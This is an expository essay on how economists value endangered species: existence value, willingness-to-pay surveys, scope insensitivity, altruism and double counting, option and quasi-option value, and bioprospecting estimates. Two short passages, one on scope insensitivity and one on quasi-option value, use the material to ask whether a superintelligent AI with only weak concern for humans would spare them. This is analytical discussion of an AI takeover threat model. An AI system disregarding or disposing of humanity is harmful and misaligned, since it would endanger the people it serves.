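# Existence value, willingness to pay and insensitivity to numbers in the valuation of endangered species

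## What existence value is and how surveys measure it

Existence value is the value a person places on something existing, apart from any use that they or anyone else makes of it. The usual examples are wild species and remote landscapes. Someone who lives far from the sea and will never see a blue whale may still be willing to give up some money to keep blue whales from dying out, and might give up something, probably less, for a rare moss that grows on a single mountainside. Economists treat this willingness to pay as a real economic value, even though the person gets no use of the species in return. Since the 1960s they have developed a theory of existence value and survey methods for expressing it in money. Psychologists and philosophers have since joined the subject, partly to dispute what the survey figures mean.

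### Krutilla and "Conservation Reconsidered"

For the first half of the twentieth century, resource economics left out existence value. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf 2016) gives as background a dispute between Gifford Pinchot, an early head of the US federal forestry service, and John Muir, who founded the Sierra Club. Pinchot wanted land managed for whatever use served the most people, while Muir held that wild nature was good in itself. Pinchot granted that people loved wild valleys but considered that love a private feeling that should carry no weight in public decisions. The ecologist Aldo Leopold later gave up on economics for much the same reason. He doubted that more than 5 per cent of the 22,000 higher plants and animals native to Wisconsin had any economic use, and he complained that conservationists who loved songbirds had to defend the birds by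 inventing shaky stories about insect control.

John Krutilla, an economist at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, drew the opposite conclusion in "Conservation Reconsidered", published in the *American Economic Review* in 1967. He argued that people's love for a species is enough to give it economic value. They are worse off if it disappears, so planners who count only the electricity from a dam or the ore from a mine leave out this loss. He wrote of people who valued the "mere existence of biological and/or geomorphological variety", and the term "existence value" came into use afterwards. Krutilla was correcting his own earlier work as well as that of other economists, since a 1958 book on river development that he wrote with Otto Eckstein had left the preservation of wilderness out of the calculation of economic efficiency.

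Banzhaf recounts that Krutilla had further reasons for giving preservation more weight. Flooding a canyon is irreversible, whereas a society that preserves it can still develop it later. Technology also continues to provide substitutes for scarce raw materials, and private firms profit from finding them, but no one manufactures a replacement for an unspoiled landscape. In *Aspects of Species Extinction*, Fisher (1987) credits Krutilla with bringing species extinction to economists' attention.

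Most economists now remember the article for its list of reasons why people value the natural environment, according to Resources for the Future's *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017). The modern version of the list is called total economic value and usually has four parts. Use value covers what people get from a species by hunting it, eating it or travelling to watch it. Option value is what a person would pay, beyond the use they expect to make, to keep a possible future use open. Bequest value comes from leaving the species to later generations, and existence value comes from the mere fact that it exists. Bequest and existence value together make up non-use value, which some economists call passive use value. These categories overlap in people's minds. A person who would pay $40 for the whale may also be thinking of their grandchildren and vaguely hoping to see one someday, and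 a survey that asks for a single figure combines these motives.

### Willingness to pay

The measure that economists use for all of these is willingness to pay (WTP), the most money a person would give up to obtain a good or prevent a loss. Put more exactly, it is the fall in income that would leave the person just as well off with the programme as they would have been without it. Let *M* be the person's income, *Q₀* the state of the species without the programme, *Q₁* its state with the programme, and *v* the level of well-being that the person reaches. WTP is then the sum that satisfies

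*v*(*M* − WTP, *Q₁*) = *v*(*M*, *Q₀*).

If someone with an income of $50,000 would be equally content with $49,960 and a surviving whale or with the full $50,000 and no whale, their willingness to pay (WTP) for the whale's survival is $40. WTP is defined by the other purchases a person would give up, not by how strongly they feel, so it depends on how much money they have.

Willingness to accept compensation is the least money a person would take to lose the good or to forgo gaining it. Income does not limit this amount. Horowitz and McConnell reviewed 45 studies and found that it was about seven times as large as WTP on average, according to the summary in the OECD's *Contingent valuation method*.

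Economists can infer WTP for ordinary goods from what people buy, but they cannot infer existence value this way. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, describes it as the purest kind of public good, because nobody can exclude a person from enjoying the knowledge that whales survive, and one person's enjoyment takes nothing from another's. Sellers therefore cannot charge for it. Economists can estimate the value of a fishing lake from anglers' travel costs, but people who never visit have no such costs. Referendums could reveal the value, but votes on such questions are rare in American states and do not happen at national level. The remaining option is to ask people, as the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed in 1947. The first application, a study of outdoor recreation, followed in 1963.

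After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Carson and colleagues surveyed the American public for the state of Alaska and estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. A separate estimate valued the recreation days lost in Prince William Sound at about $4 million. Nearly all of the $3 billion came from people who had no plan to go there. Researchers sponsored by Exxon concluded that the survey method was unreliable. In response, the US government convened a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, which gave the method cautious support in 1993.

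### A contingent valuation survey, step by step

In contingent valuation, researchers describe a programme and its cost to respondents and ask whether, or how much, they would pay. A government might use this method to estimate what its citizens would pay to save a population of 300 whales. Serious surveys are detailed. The *Exxon Valdez* questionnaire had 39 pages, plus 14 pages of maps and photographs.

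The researchers first describe the programme, such as slower shipping and the removal of fishing nets from the feeding grounds. Carson advises that a person without a high-school degree should be able to follow the description, and that the plan should look workable. The description must also state how long the protection lasts, since the OECD notes that saving black rhinos for 50 years is worth only a fraction of saving them indefinitely. Respondents fill gaps with their own assumptions, and sometimes override what the researchers tell them. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, imagines a habitat that shelters five endangered species. If researchers tell respondents that buying the habitat will protect two of the species, respondents may sensibly conclude that it will protect all five, and answer accordingly.

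The survey then describes the baseline, which is what will happen if the government does nothing. In the whale survey, the baseline might be that the population dies out within 40 years. WTP is the value of the difference between two futures, so a respondent who expects the whales to recover anyway is valuing a much smaller change than the researchers suppose.

The payment vehicle is the way the respondent would pay, such as a tax, a surcharge on the water bill or a donation. Donations can distort answers, even though they seem a natural way to pay for protecting wildlife. A respondent who wants the whales saved can promise a generous gift in the survey, which makes a fundraising campaign more likely, and then let others pay. The OECD reports that when Champ and colleagues asked about a plan to create open space in Boulder County, Colorado, stated WTP was significantly lower under a tax than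 under voluntary contributions. Taxes can also distort answers, because some respondents vote no out of opposition to any new tax, regardless of what they think of whales. Researchers need follow-up questions to identify these respondents.

Early surveys often asked people to name the most they would pay, but few people have ever considered what a whale population is worth to them, and the replies included many refusals, zeros and implausible figures. It is now more common to name one cost, varied at random between respondents, and ask for a yes or no vote on the programme. Carson argues that this format gives respondents a reason to answer truthfully, provided they think that the government may act on the result, that they would have to pay if it did, and that their answer will not affect later offers. Under those conditions, a person does best to vote yes when the programme is worth at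 least its cost to them. However, the format tends to produce higher estimates than the alternatives, perhaps because some people dislike saying no to an interviewer, and each vote shows only whether the respondent's WTP is above or below one figure.

If enough people vote, researchers need to ask each person about only one figure. For example, they could interview 1,000 households about the whale programme, splitting them at random into five groups and asking each group about a different one-off tax.

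| One-off tax | Households asked | Yes votes | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 200 | 134 | 67% |
| $20 | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| $50 | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| $100 | 200 | 46 | 23% |
| $200 | 200 | 8 | 4% |

Because chance alone decided which household faced which tax, the falling share of yes votes approximates how the whole population would vote as the price rose. The median WTP is the cost at which exactly half would vote yes. Here it lies between $20 and $50, and a straight line between those two points puts it at $40. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, who apply the method to language models, use a coarser rule and take the first tax at which fewer than half vote yes, which in this example would be $50. They also fit a smooth curve, the logit, in which the probability of a yes vote at tax *t* is

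Pr(yes) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*α* − *βt*))].

The probability is one half when *α* = *βt*, so the median is *α*/*β*. The invented votes above fit *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.02, which again gives $40.

The mean is harder to estimate. Suppose the researchers assign each household the lowest value consistent with the votes: nothing for the 33 per cent who would refuse even $5, $5 for the 7 per cent whose limit lies between $5 and $20, and so on up the table. The mean is then about $41. But the 4 per cent who accepted $200 might have a limit of $201 or $2,000. If it is $2,000, the mean rises to about $113, while the median doesn't change. Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat tails and truncated bids in contingent valuation*, found this problem in a survey about an endangered shorebird, and showed that it also affects estimators that assume no particular curve. The choice between mean and median matters because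 cost-benefit analysis requires the mean, multiplied by the number of households, whereas the median is the better guide to what a majority would agree to pay.

### Choice experiments

A contingent valuation survey of this sort values one programme as a whole. In a choice experiment, people choose among options that differ in several features and in cost, so that researchers can infer a value for each feature. A respondent might see one option with 500 whales, a protected feeding ground and a tax of $60, another with 300 whales, no protected ground and a tax of $20, and a third with no programme and no tax. Each respondent makes several such choices, each with a different mix of features. The researchers then estimate how much each feature adds to an option's appeal and how much each dollar of cost subtracts from it. If 100 more whales add 0.3 on the model's scale and each dollar subtracts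 0.02, the 100 whales are worth 0.3 / 0.02, or $15.

The OECD's *Discrete choice experiments* recommends choice experiments for environmental changes with several dimensions, where the trade-offs between them matter. They are more demanding for respondents, who can handle only so much information before they tire or fall back on shortcuts. They also show respondents different numbers of whales side by side, whereas a respondent to the yes/no survey may see only one number, with nothing to compare it to. This difference matters when researchers test whether numbers affect the answer.

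Both methods ask respondents about a hypothetical market, and what people say they would pay can differ from what they pay when the payment is real. Economists call this gap hypothetical bias. MARBEFES (2026), a European research project on marine biodiversity, describes this weakness as the trade-off for being able to measure non-use values at all.

### Small sums and weak response to numbers

Research with these methods has produced two results that seem at odds with how strongly people speak about extinction. The sums that most people state for a species are small relative to their incomes, and actual payments are often smaller still. The stated sums also often rise little or not at all with the number of animals saved, a pattern called scope insensitivity. It would appear in the whale survey if median WTP were $40 among households offered 300 whales and $42 among those offered 3,000.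 Most economists would expect a clearer rise than that, although economic theory does not require a tenfold one, because incomes are limited and each additional whale may matter less than the one before. Researchers have disputed how common the pattern is, and whether careful survey design removes it, since the psychologist Daniel Kahneman raised the matter in the 1980s.

The results bear on the debate over superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans in almost every domain. Some people argue that such a system would spare humanity because doing so would take very little of its resources, so even a faint concern for humans would be enough. Humans are in roughly that position towards whales and mosses, since they have great power over them and some concern for them, and can often afford to protect them. What people say they would pay, and do pay, to protect other species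 is therefore limited and contestable evidence about how much a weak preference protects those who depend on it.

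## Why economists and philosophers disagree about existence value

A respondent who would pay $40 to save the whales has not said why, and economists and philosophers disagree about how to interpret the amount. Stevens, More and Glass went back to people who had said how much they would contribute to funds for bald eagles, Atlantic salmon, wild turkeys and coyotes, and asked them why they would pay. Bergstrom (2004) reports in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* that about 40 per cent spoke of doing their fair share to help preserve wildlife. Others mentioned the pleasure of knowing that the animals would continue to exist, or of having contributed to a good cause.

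### What the $40 might express

The account closest to ordinary economics treats the whales' survival like any other good. The respondent enjoys knowing that whales exist, would lose that enjoyment if they died out, and would pay $40 to keep it. To count as existence value, the enjoyment has to depend on whales being alive. *Existence Value, Welfare and Altruism* (Aldred, 1994) points out that books and films about a species continue to give pleasure after it has died out, so an economist who counted that pleasure as existence value would have to say that an extinct species has existence value.

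The respondent may instead have no feeling for whales but want them saved for other people, such as a sister who loves watching them or grandchildren who they expect will too. Krutilla's idea of a value apart from anyone's use would exclude this motive, but economists have not applied it consistently. Aldred lists seven works that appear to include such second-hand enjoyment in existence value and seven that exclude it. Including it has the odd result that, on the usual formal model, someone who wanted the whales saved only to annoy a neighbour who hates them would count as valuing their existence.

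Third, the respondent may think paying is right but expect no benefit from it. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment in 1977. People act from sympathy when another's suffering makes them feel worse, so that relieving it also relieves them. They act from commitment when they choose something they believe will leave them worse off than an available alternative. The philosopher Mark Sagoff makes a related distinction between consumers, who look after their own wants, and citizens, who ask what is good for the community. If people answer surveys as citizens, the $40 is closer to an opinion about policy than to the amount a personal benefit is worth to them.

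Finally, the respondent may judge that whales have intrinsic value, meaning that they matter whether or not anybody enjoys them. This judgment is about whales and could be true or false, whereas the enjoyment in the first account is a fact about the respondent.

Survey answers may not be enough to tell these motives apart. Blamey, Common and Quiggin argued in 1995 that households have consistent preferences among private goods but not among private and public goods taken together. If so, contingent valuation cannot recover a meaningful value. Curtis and McConnell, in *The citizen versus consumer hypothesis*, replied that either the citizen model or the ordinary economic model with altruism added can explain the motives behind people's choices about public goods.

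### Altruism and double counting

The motive matters because cost-benefit analysis adds up willingness to pay (WTP) across people and compares the total with the cost. If everyone is selfish and the total exceeds the cost, the bill can be divided so that everyone is better off, but this may not be possible if some people are altruistic.

Suppose Ben loves watching whales and would pay $100 to save a local population. Anna has no interest in whales, but she is fond of Ben, and each dollar of benefit to him is worth 50 cents to her. She says she would pay $50 for Ben to have his whales. An analyst adds the two answers, gets $150, and recommends a programme that costs $120. The table shows the results of several ways of splitting the bill. Anna's net gain is half of Ben's, minus what she pays.

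| Ben pays | Anna pays | Ben's net gain | Anna's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $120 | $100 | −$70 |
| $60 | $60 | $40 | −$40 |
| $100 | $20 | $0 | −$20 |
| $120 | $0 | −$20 | −$10 |

Somebody loses under every split. The analyst counted Anna's pleasure at Ben's benefit but not her displeasure at his bill. Counting only Ben's own $100 gives the right answer, which is to reject the programme if it costs $120 and accept it if it costs, say, $80.

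Bergstrom states the general result. Let *vⱼ* be person *j*'s private well-being, as *j* sees it, and let person *i*'s overall ranking of outcomes be

*Uᵢ*(*v₁*, *v₂*, …, *vₙ*),

which rises with *vᵢ* and never falls when someone else's *v* rises. Economists call such a person a pure altruist, because they accept other people's own view of what is good for them. If the sum of private values exceeds the cost, some division of the bill raises everyone's *v*, and therefore everyone's *U*. The converse does not always hold, because a programme that fails this test may still please everyone if some people would gladly give up comforts for others. But often a gift of cash would please them just as well. Bergstrom proves that if no such gifts remain to be made, and under standard assumptions about diminishing returns, private values are enough to show the direction of improvement. If they add up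 to less than the cost of a little more of the public good, no increase in it can benefit everyone.

Paul Milgrom brought this argument into the dispute over contingent valuation in his 1993 paper "Is Sympathy an Economic Value?", and concluded that analysts should add up only private valuations. Michael Hanemann objected that a valuation with an altruistic motive is as legitimate as any other. Altruistic valuations can be large. Viscusi, Magat and Forrest found that people in Greensboro, North Carolina, would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for the whole state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

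Hanemann's objection is stronger for some kinds of altruism than for others. McConnell (1997), in *Does Altruism Undermine Existence Value?*, shows that the consequences for cost-benefit analysis depend on whether the altruist is paternalistic. A paternalistic Anna wants Ben to have his whales and does not mind what they cost him. Ben could then pay $90 and Anna $30, leaving him $10 better off and her $20 better off, so the analyst's total of $150 was correct. The same arithmetic applies if Anna cares about the whales themselves, because her $50 then has nothing to do with Ben. The double-counting argument therefore applies to non-paternalistic altruism, which surveys may pick up, but not to existence value in the strict sense.

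In practice, a survey may collect both private and altruistic values. Bergstrom discusses a typical question, which asks the most a household would pay for a 10 per cent increase in the whooping crane population. Respondents could take this to mean what they would give if the increase depended on them alone, or the largest tax they would accept for themselves and people like them. A strong altruist may name a much larger sum under the first reading, but cost-benefit analysis needs the second. A yes/no vote on a tax that everyone would pay comes closer to the second reading. Bergstrom would also ask people to ignore any benefit to others, but concedes that private and altruistic values are hard to separate for endangered species.

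### Payments from duty

Commitment raises a different problem, because the definition of WTP assumes that the programme makes up for the payment. Someone who pays $40 out of duty and gets no satisfaction from it is $40 worse off. The equation that defines WTP still has a solution for this person, but only if *v* represents what they would choose rather than how well their life goes.

Brookshire, Eubanks and Sorg concluded in 1986 that such payments do not belong in cost-benefit analysis because it assumes that choice, preference and welfare coincide. Mitchell and Carson included the payments, arguing that they involve no sacrifice because people who act on ethical beliefs get satisfaction from obeying norms they have absorbed. Aldred rejects both positions. He replies to Mitchell and Carson that some ethical choices involve no sacrifice, but others may. A parent, for example, may want their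 children to do well after the parent has died, but will never experience the result. He replies to Brookshire and colleagues that economists define efficiency by what people prefer, and that a strict welfare test would also disqualify many payments for ordinary use. This second reply seems right, but an analyst who accepts it can no longer describe the total as a measure of how much better off people will be.

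Hart and Latacz-Lohmann trace the difficulty to Krutilla. They describe the theory of demand for environmental goods as a case of what Sen called "definitional egoism", in which economists treat whatever a person chooses as being in that person's own interest. They would use contingent valuation to judge realistic policy packages and stop trying to extract abstract values from it.

Aldred proposes redefining existence value as the value a person assigns to a good beyond any change they expect in their own welfare. He thinks this helps explain why people ask for much more to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it. Someone who would pay £100 towards saving 100 people from famine would not regard £100, or any larger sum, as compensation for letting them starve, because the loss is not the donor's own. The same may be true of a species. Duty cannot explain the whole gap, though, since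 people also ask more to give up a coffee mug than they would pay for one.

Aldred also cites a New England survey in which 79 per cent agreed that every wild species has a right to live, whether it helps or harms people. Most respondents still refused when the researchers asked them to pay a hypothetical sum. He reads many of these refusals as protests from people who object to pricing a moral commitment they hold. That is plausible, but the figures also fit the less flattering explanation that people readily agree with a statement when it costs them nothing.

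### Whether to include existence value in cost-benefit analysis

In 1992, the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* published two opposing papers in the same issue, *Why existence value should not be used in cost-benefit analysis* (Rosenthal and Nelson, 1992) and *Why existence value should be used in cost-benefit analysis* (Kopp, 1992). In 1993, the journal added what it called a third view. Nelson later argued that existence value carries so many value judgements that it is "more at home in theology than in economics".

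In *Is Existence Value Appropriate for Regulatory Benefit–Cost Analysis?*, Binder (2020) makes a narrower case for excluding existence value. He accepts cost-benefit analysis and survey methods as adequate, but concludes that including existence value makes an analysis less objective, its values harder to compare on one scale, and their moral significance less clear. However, leaving existence value out of the total in effect sets it at zero, which few people would defend for the whale. An agency can avoid both problems by reporting existence value separately from the total, though officials must then decide how much weight to give it.

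In the United States, Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing regulations, counts existence and bequest values as non-use value and warns agencies that overlooking them may significantly understate benefits or costs. It says agencies need not measure general altruism, because concern for other people's welfare should add equally to benefits and costs. Much the same reasoning rules out Anna's $50. This version of the circular dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, and an executive order of January 2025 directed the budget office to reinstate it.

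### Existence value and intrinsic value

In *On the relation between ecosystem services, intrinsic value, existence value and economic valuation*, Davidson (2013) argues that conservationists sometimes mistake existence value for the economist's version of intrinsic value. He divides non-use value into warm glow, the satisfaction of acting altruistically towards nature, and existence value, the satisfaction of knowing that nature exists. He attributes the latter to a human need for self-transcendence. Both are benefits to people. If everyone stopped caring about whales, their existence value would fall to zero, but any intrinsic value they have would stay the same.

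Aldred takes a middle position. He thinks value requires someone to recognise it, but that a person can recognise that a whale has value for its own sake, and will then probably be willing to give something up for it. On this view, existence value and intrinsic value overlap but are not the same. A rainforest might have existence value because other species depend on it, even if it has no value in its own right. Attfield (1998) also compares the two concepts in *Existence value and intrinsic value*. Aldred names him among the philosophers who defend an ethic in which non-human creatures have moral interests.

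Davidson and Aldred use "existence value" in nearly opposite senses: Davidson means a satisfaction, while Aldred means what remains of a person's valuation after the satisfactions are subtracted. If respondents are paying for the pleasant belief that the whales have survived, a convincing lie would serve them as well as the whales' survival. Most people would feel cheated if they discovered the lie, which suggests that they wanted the whales to live and not only to believe that they did. But on either definition, a survey measures how much people respond to the whales' value, so a low figure is not evidence that the whales matter little.

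### A kind and its members

Caring that a kind of thing exists is different from caring about what its members want or suffer. Someone might pay to save blue whales from extinction but pay nothing to free a single blue whale from a fishing net, if the population could withstand the loss. Someone else might pay to free an entangled whale of a common species, even though its death would not bring the species closer to extinction. People can care about a moss only in the first way, because a moss does not want or suffer anything.

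The two attitudes can also conflict. When conservationists poison the rats on an island to save a rare seabird, a person who cares only about kinds has no reason to object, since rats are in no danger of dying out. A person who cares about individual animals has to weigh the deaths of the rats against the lives of the birds. The philosopher Elliott Sober compared people who want a species preserved in its wild habitat, not only in zoos, with art historians who want to save Venice as a whole, not just particular frescoes. People who value a kind in this way want more than its survival, but they still need not care whether the animals are comfortable.

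Surveys often blur this distinction. The New England statement said that "species" have a right to live, and respondents who agreed may have been thinking of individual animals. If a question describes a programme that both enlarges a population and reduces painful deaths, the answers will combine both kinds of concern in a single figure. A choice experiment could separate them by independently varying the number of whales and the number killed in nets. The answers could differ widely, because a person who values only the persistence of the species may pay no more for 3,000 secure whales than for 300, while a person who cares about each whale has ten times as many animals to care about.

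## The value of keeping a species when its loss is irreversible

A person who doesn't care about whales or mosses, as species or as individuals, may still have a selfish reason to keep them. A species with no known use could turn out to contain a drug or a crop gene, and extinction permanently removes that chance. Economists have valued this chance in two ways and have confusingly called both "option value". The older concept depends on people's dislike of risk, while the newer one, quasi-option value, depends on what a society can learn by waiting.

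### Option value and risk

Burton Weisbrod introduced the idea of option value in 1964. Many people who might one day visit a national park never do, so the owner collects nothing from them, yet they would pay something to keep the possibility open. Later economists defined option value as the option price minus the expected surplus. The option price is the most a person would pay now, before knowing whether they will want to visit, to guarantee access. The expected surplus is the benefit they would get from visiting minus the cost of the visit, averaged over the possible outcomes.

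Cicchetti and Freeman concluded in 1971 that option value, the extra amount a risk-averse person would pay for a guarantee, is never negative. Schmalensee found a year later that it could be positive or negative. Anderson (1980) reconciled the two results in *A note on option value and the expected value of consumer's surplus*.

Option value can be positive or negative, depending on when a person will want the good. Suppose someone will earn either $30,000 or $60,000 next year, with equal chances, and their well-being rises with the logarithm of income. They will want to go whale watching at only one of these incomes, and the trip will then be worth $1,000 more to them than it costs, so their expected surplus is $500. If they will want the trip in the bad year, because they will be working shorter hours, a guarantee that it will be available benefits them when money is scarce. They would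 pay about $664 for the guarantee, which makes option value $164. If they will want the trip only in the good year, they would pay only about $331, because the guarantee costs them money in the bad year and benefits them only when they are better off. Option value is then −$169.

Here the person is unsure whether they will want to see whales. If they are instead sure that they will, but unsure whether any whales will be left, protecting the whales works like ordinary insurance, and Richard Bishop showed in 1982 that option value is then positive. But analysts usually face both kinds of uncertainty. *Option Price and Option Value*, a chapter in a textbook on cost-benefit analysis, reports that economists now generally consider option price the correct measure of willingness to pay (WTP) under uncertainty. On this view, option value is a correction to expected use value, and analysts cannot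 assume that it adds to the total.

### Quasi-option value

Quasi-option value is the gain from delaying an irreversible decision while information is still arriving. The OECD gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Kenneth Arrow, who later co-chaired the panel on contingent valuation, helped to develop the idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, studied irreversible decisions.

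Suppose a government can drain a marsh for farmland now or decide later. Draining it now brings $10 million in the first period. In the second period the farmland is worth $40 million, whether the government drained the marsh early or late. The marsh contains a little-known plant that has a one in four chance of proving useful. If it does, the intact marsh will be worth $120 million in the second period. Otherwise the intact marsh will be worth nothing. All sums are present values.

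| Plan | Plant useful (1 in 4) | Plant useless (3 in 4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain now | $50m | $50m | $50m |
| Wait, learn nothing, then drain | $40m | $40m | $40m |
| Wait, learn nothing, keep the marsh | $120m | $0 | $30m |
| Wait, learn about the plant, then choose | $120m | $40m | $60m |

If the government will learn nothing more about the plant, it should drain the marsh at once, because doing so is worth $50 million and the alternatives are worth $40 million and $30 million. If botanists will study the plant before the second period, the government should wait. It can then keep the marsh if the plant is useful and drain it if not, which is worth $60 million on average. Learning raises the value of waiting from $40 million to $60 million, so the quasi-option value is $20 million. If the study is coming, the government should drain now only if doing so brings more than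 $20 million in the first period.

In general, let *D* be the later value of the drained marsh and *S* the later value of the intact marsh, which is uncertain. Then

quasi-option value = E[max(*S*, *D*)] − max(E[*S*], *D*),

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is the average result of choosing after the facts are in, and the second is the result of making the best single choice beforehand. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, prove that this difference is never negative. It is zero if nothing the government could learn would change its choice, as when the plant could at most make the marsh worth $35 million.

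The $20 million is more than the information is worth to the government. If it could not learn anything more, the government would drain the marsh and have $50 million, so the botanists' work improves its position by only $10 million. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) uses a similar distinction to connect two branches of the literature. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already chosen to preserve. The option value in Dixit and Pindyck's work on business investment is the net value of preserving when one can learn, which is $10 million in this example.

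The proof assumes that the choice is between draining the whole marsh and leaving it alone. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions change when partial development is possible. However, *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) shows under its own assumptions that the prospect of learning increases the share of an area worth preserving. The proof also assumes that the botanists learn equally well whether or not anyone develops the land. If the government could learn the land's value only by draining part of it, early draining could have value as a source of information.

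The government maximises the expected sum, so this calculation requires neither risk aversion nor concern for the plant. A government that cared only about money would still wait, but three times in four it would then drain the marsh. The protection also depends on the living plant being the only source of the information. If a few seeds in a freezer would do as well, the reason for keeping the marsh disappears. The claim that an AI would keep humans because they might prove useful has the same weakness.

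*The Economic Value of Biodiversity Preservation* (Agliardi, Agliardi and Spanjers, 2024) separates two kinds of uncertainty. In its analysis, risk that decision-makers can calculate gives them a reason to preserve species. Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, weakens that reason and speeds the extinction of lower-value species. This is awkward for the theory's usual application, because nobody knows the probability that an unstudied plant will prove useful.

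### A wild relative of maize

In the 1970s, botanists searching the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico found *Zea diploperennis*, a wild relative of maize that grows back every year. Farmers have to replant ordinary maize annually. Fisher and Krutilla estimate that a successful perennial hybrid might save about $4 billion a year in seed and ground preparation in the United States, based on about $150 a hectare across 28 million hectares, but they call the figure highly conjectural. The wild plant is also resistant to several major maize viruses.

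Fisher and Hanemann used the discovery to show how one might calculate quasi-option value in practice. They assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the habitat would lead to a cheaper kind of maize, worth at most $6.82 billion a year. The expected future benefit was $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. Even so, quasi-option value was $0.328 billion. A planner should therefore preserve the land unless developing it immediately would bring at least $0.328 billion more than preserving it. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would develop it for any gain.

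The benefits of development were also assumptions, chosen to be of the same order of magnitude as those of preservation, so the result illustrates the method more than it estimates the habitat's worth. It does show that a species can affect the decision even when the expected benefit of keeping it is only a quarter of the expected benefit of losing it. However, *Zea diploperennis* was unusually promising, and most species are not so closely related to a major crop.

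### The marginal species in drug discovery

Medicine seems to offer a more general argument for keeping species. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting*, by the economist David Simpson (1997), reports that nearly a quarter of prescription medicines in the United States contained active ingredients derived from plants. But how much one more species is worth to a drug company depends on how many others it could test. Tea and coffee both contain caffeine, so a company that had found it in one would gain nothing by finding it in the other.

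Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated an upper bound on the value of the marginal species, meaning one species more or less. For a single search, it is the expected profit from testing the species multiplied by the chance that every other species fails:

*v* = (*pR* − *c*)(1 − *p*)ᴺ.

They set *p*, the chance that any given species yields the drug, at 12 in a million; *R*, the revenue from success, at $450 million; *c*, the cost of a test, at $3,600; and *N*, the number of other plant species, at 250,000. The expected profit from a test is then $1,800, and the chance that all the others fail is about 5 per cent, so the species is worth about $90 per search. If there are 10.5 searches a year forever and future returns are discounted at 10 per cent, it is worth about $9,400.

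If each species were ten times as likely to yield a drug, the value of the marginal species would fall to practically nothing, because some other species would almost certainly supply the drug. If the chance were below 8 in a million, testing would not cover its cost. Companies would pay only for the habitat that keeps species alive, and the corresponding value was about $21 a hectare in western Ecuador, the richest of 18 biodiversity hotspots, and 20 cents a hectare in California.

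In *Valuing Research Leads*, Rausser and Small (1999) objected that companies do not test species at random. Plants in places full of insects often evolve chemical defences, and traditional healers already know which plants have effects. Yellowstone's hot springs have unusual bacteria, and the US National Park Service was granting about 25 permits a year to collect samples there. A company should pay extra for access to promising places, because starting there avoids many failed tests. Using much of the earlier data, Rausser and Small put the value of land in western Ecuador at $9,177 a hectare. They agreed that species of no special promise would still bring in almost nothing.

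Rausser and Small's point about how companies search is persuasive, but it explains very little of their higher figure. Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, reran their model with the sites in random order, and the value in western Ecuador fell only to $8,836. Costello and Ward traced the rest of the gap to other differences between the two calculations.

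| Change from the $21 calculation to the $9,177 one | Value multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Counting only species inside the hotspots as rivals | 12.5 |
| Letting species rise in proportion to land area | 4 |
| More searches each year | 2.5 |
| Cheaper tests | 2.5 |
| A slip in the discounting code | 1.1 |
| Letting sites differ in promise | about 1.2 |
| Searching the best sites first | 1.04 |

Costello and Ward found that neither side had defended its figures in detail, so they collected a range for each figure from published studies and testing laboratories. Their average for the richest hotspot was $1.23 a hectare, or $14 if companies could identify the better species in advance. The most favourable combination of figures gave $300 a hectare. This supports Simpson and colleagues' view that profits from drug discovery would rarely pay an owner to leave a forest standing.

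That result applies to a small additional loss, and it can mislead if officials apply it to one extinction after another. Each extinction may lose little value while many substitutes remain, but the substitutes eventually run out. Costello and Ward calculate that if only 62,500 plant species were left, the average value of the richest land would rise to about $700 a hectare. Persson (2016), in *Option Value, Substitutable Species, and Ecosystem Services*, considers species that play the same role in an ecosystem, such as pollinating a crop. Having a substitute lowers a species' value, but the species is also a reserve in case the substitute fails. He argues that this reserve value is often enough to make the species worth more than the project that threatens it. The drug calculation already includes a similar reserve value, because a species adds value only when all the others have failed,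 but with 250,000 others the amount is small.

### The safe minimum standard

Calculations like these need probabilities, and nobody has good ones for most species. According to *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation* (Vaughn, 1997), Ciriacy-Wantrup, who in 1947 had proposed asking people about their WTP, offered a simpler rule in his 1952 book on resource conservation. This rule, the safe minimum standard, sets a level below which society does not let a resource fall. For an animal, the level might be a minimum breeding population and enough habitat to support it. *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (Bishop, 1978) gave the rule its best-known form, which is to avoid extinction unless the social costs of doing so are unacceptably large.

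Bishop based the rule on game theory. A player who knows nothing about the odds might choose the action whose worst result is least bad, and he argued that this means preserving the species. He withdrew the argument thirteen years later in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, where he and Ready showed that two equally plausible games give opposite answers. Suppose that saving a plant costs $10 million and a disease would cost $1 billion. In the first game, the plant is known to cure the disease, but the disease may never arrive. Saving the plant loses at most $10 million, while letting it die could lose $1 billion, so the cautious player saves it. In the second game, the disease is already here, but the plant may not cure it. Saving the plant could lose $1.01 billion if it turns out not to be a cure, while letting it die loses at most $1 billion, so the cautious player lets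 it die.

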